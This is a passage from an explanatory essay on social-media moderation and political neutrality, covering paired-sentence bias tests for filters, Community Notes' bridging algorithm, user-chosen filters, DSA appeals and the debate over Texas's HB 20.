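The method is simple to adapt to a filter. A tester could submit "The IRA were right to use violence" and the same sentence about the Ulster Volunteer Force, then repeat this for hundreds of pairs of groups. If the filter removed one sentence in a pair and kept the other, the tester would have found either a bias or a relevant difference between the groups, and somebody would have to decide which. A relevant difference might be that one group killed far more civilians, or that a government banned only one of them. A filter that wrongly removed both sentences every time would pass the test, so testers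 also have to measure accuracy.

### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, estimates how helpful a note is after allowing for the political sympathies of the people who rated it:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software learns the positions from how people rate notes, without asking which party they support. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the raters are equally generous, and half have a position of +1 and half −1. If everyone at +1 rates a note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, a note position of 0.5 fully explains the ratings (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so the note's helpfulness is zero. If both groups rate another note 1, its position is zero and its helpfulness is 0.5. X generally publishes a note when its helpfulness reaches about 0.4, so it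 would publish only the second. The real calculation also gives more conservative scores when there are few ratings.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 posts on X and estimated that a published note reduced later reposts by 46% and likes by 44%. Over a post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. A system that waits for raters to agree would be too slow for a livestreamed attack.

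The method also depends on which disagreement the software treats as important. If it learns a split between left and right, both camps could approve a note that a religious minority considers unfair. They could also agree that a small radical movement is extremist, even though its members would say both camps defend the same unjust system. Renault and colleagues found that requiring agreement across the divide didn't produce equal numbers of notes about each party.

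### Filters that users choose

On Bluesky, organisations and individuals can run their own labelling services. Users subscribe to the ones they trust and choose whether to hide posts with a given label, cover them with a warning or show them. One reader could hide all praise for armed groups while a historian left it visible. HB 20 specifically allows platforms to help users filter what they see, so a platform could perhaps use this method to let a Texan hide the post praising the embassy bombing without breaking the law.

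Outsiders can also build filters for platforms that don't offer them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer of these posts for ten days felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that outside filters can work, but it doesn't show which filters people would choose, because the researchers chose how the feeds changed.

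Personal filters reduce the need for everyone to accept one definition of extremism. But they don't protect people targeted by incitement, who may be attacked by someone who chose to see it. A platform still has to decide what to remove for everyone and what to hide by default from the many users who never change their settings.

### Rules, reasons and appeals

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must publish their moderation rules and tell users why they removed a post. Users can complain to the platform and then to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. HB 20 also requires disclosures and a complaint procedure, but the Supreme Court gave these much less attention than the law's ban on viewpoint discrimination.

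According to the European Commission, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, which shows that outside review corrects mistakes that a platform's own procedures miss. The 52% isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

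An appeal can establish whether a platform followed its rule on praising listed groups, but usually not whether the rule is fair or the group belongs on the list. If a rule is one-sided, a good appeals system will make its enforcement more consistent but won't make the rule fairer. Publishing the rule at least lets users see that it is one-sided and argue about it.

### The case for a legal duty

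Supporters of neutrality laws can reply that all these measures leave the companies in charge. X decides how notes work, and a platform can withdraw user-chosen filters. Dissatisfied users can move to another service, but their audience may not follow. A few unelected firms can therefore set the limits of political debate for billions of people. When Meta loosened its rules on immigration and gender in January 2025, it changed what people in many countries could say without approval from any of their parliaments. People who welcomed that change still have reason to worry that the next one could tighten the rules.

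This argument is strongest against secret or inconsistent rules. It is weaker as a defence of HB 20, which would replace the companies' limits with a limit that few users seem to want, since most people in the surveys supported removing severe hate speech. Letting officials judge neutrality also has dangers. The 2025 order named DEI as a dogma, and another government could name Christian nationalism instead. EFF considered the platforms' moderation "deeply flawed" in 2019 but thought a government agency policing bias would make matters worse.

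A narrower duty would require large platforms to publish their rules and apply them equally to different political sides. Meta could still ban praise for the IRA's violence, but it would also have to remove praise for a comparable unionist group's violence or explain why it treated the two differently. After *Moody*, American courts might reject even this duty, because choosing to favour one side can also be a form of expression. European law is already closer to such a duty, since the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their own restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately.
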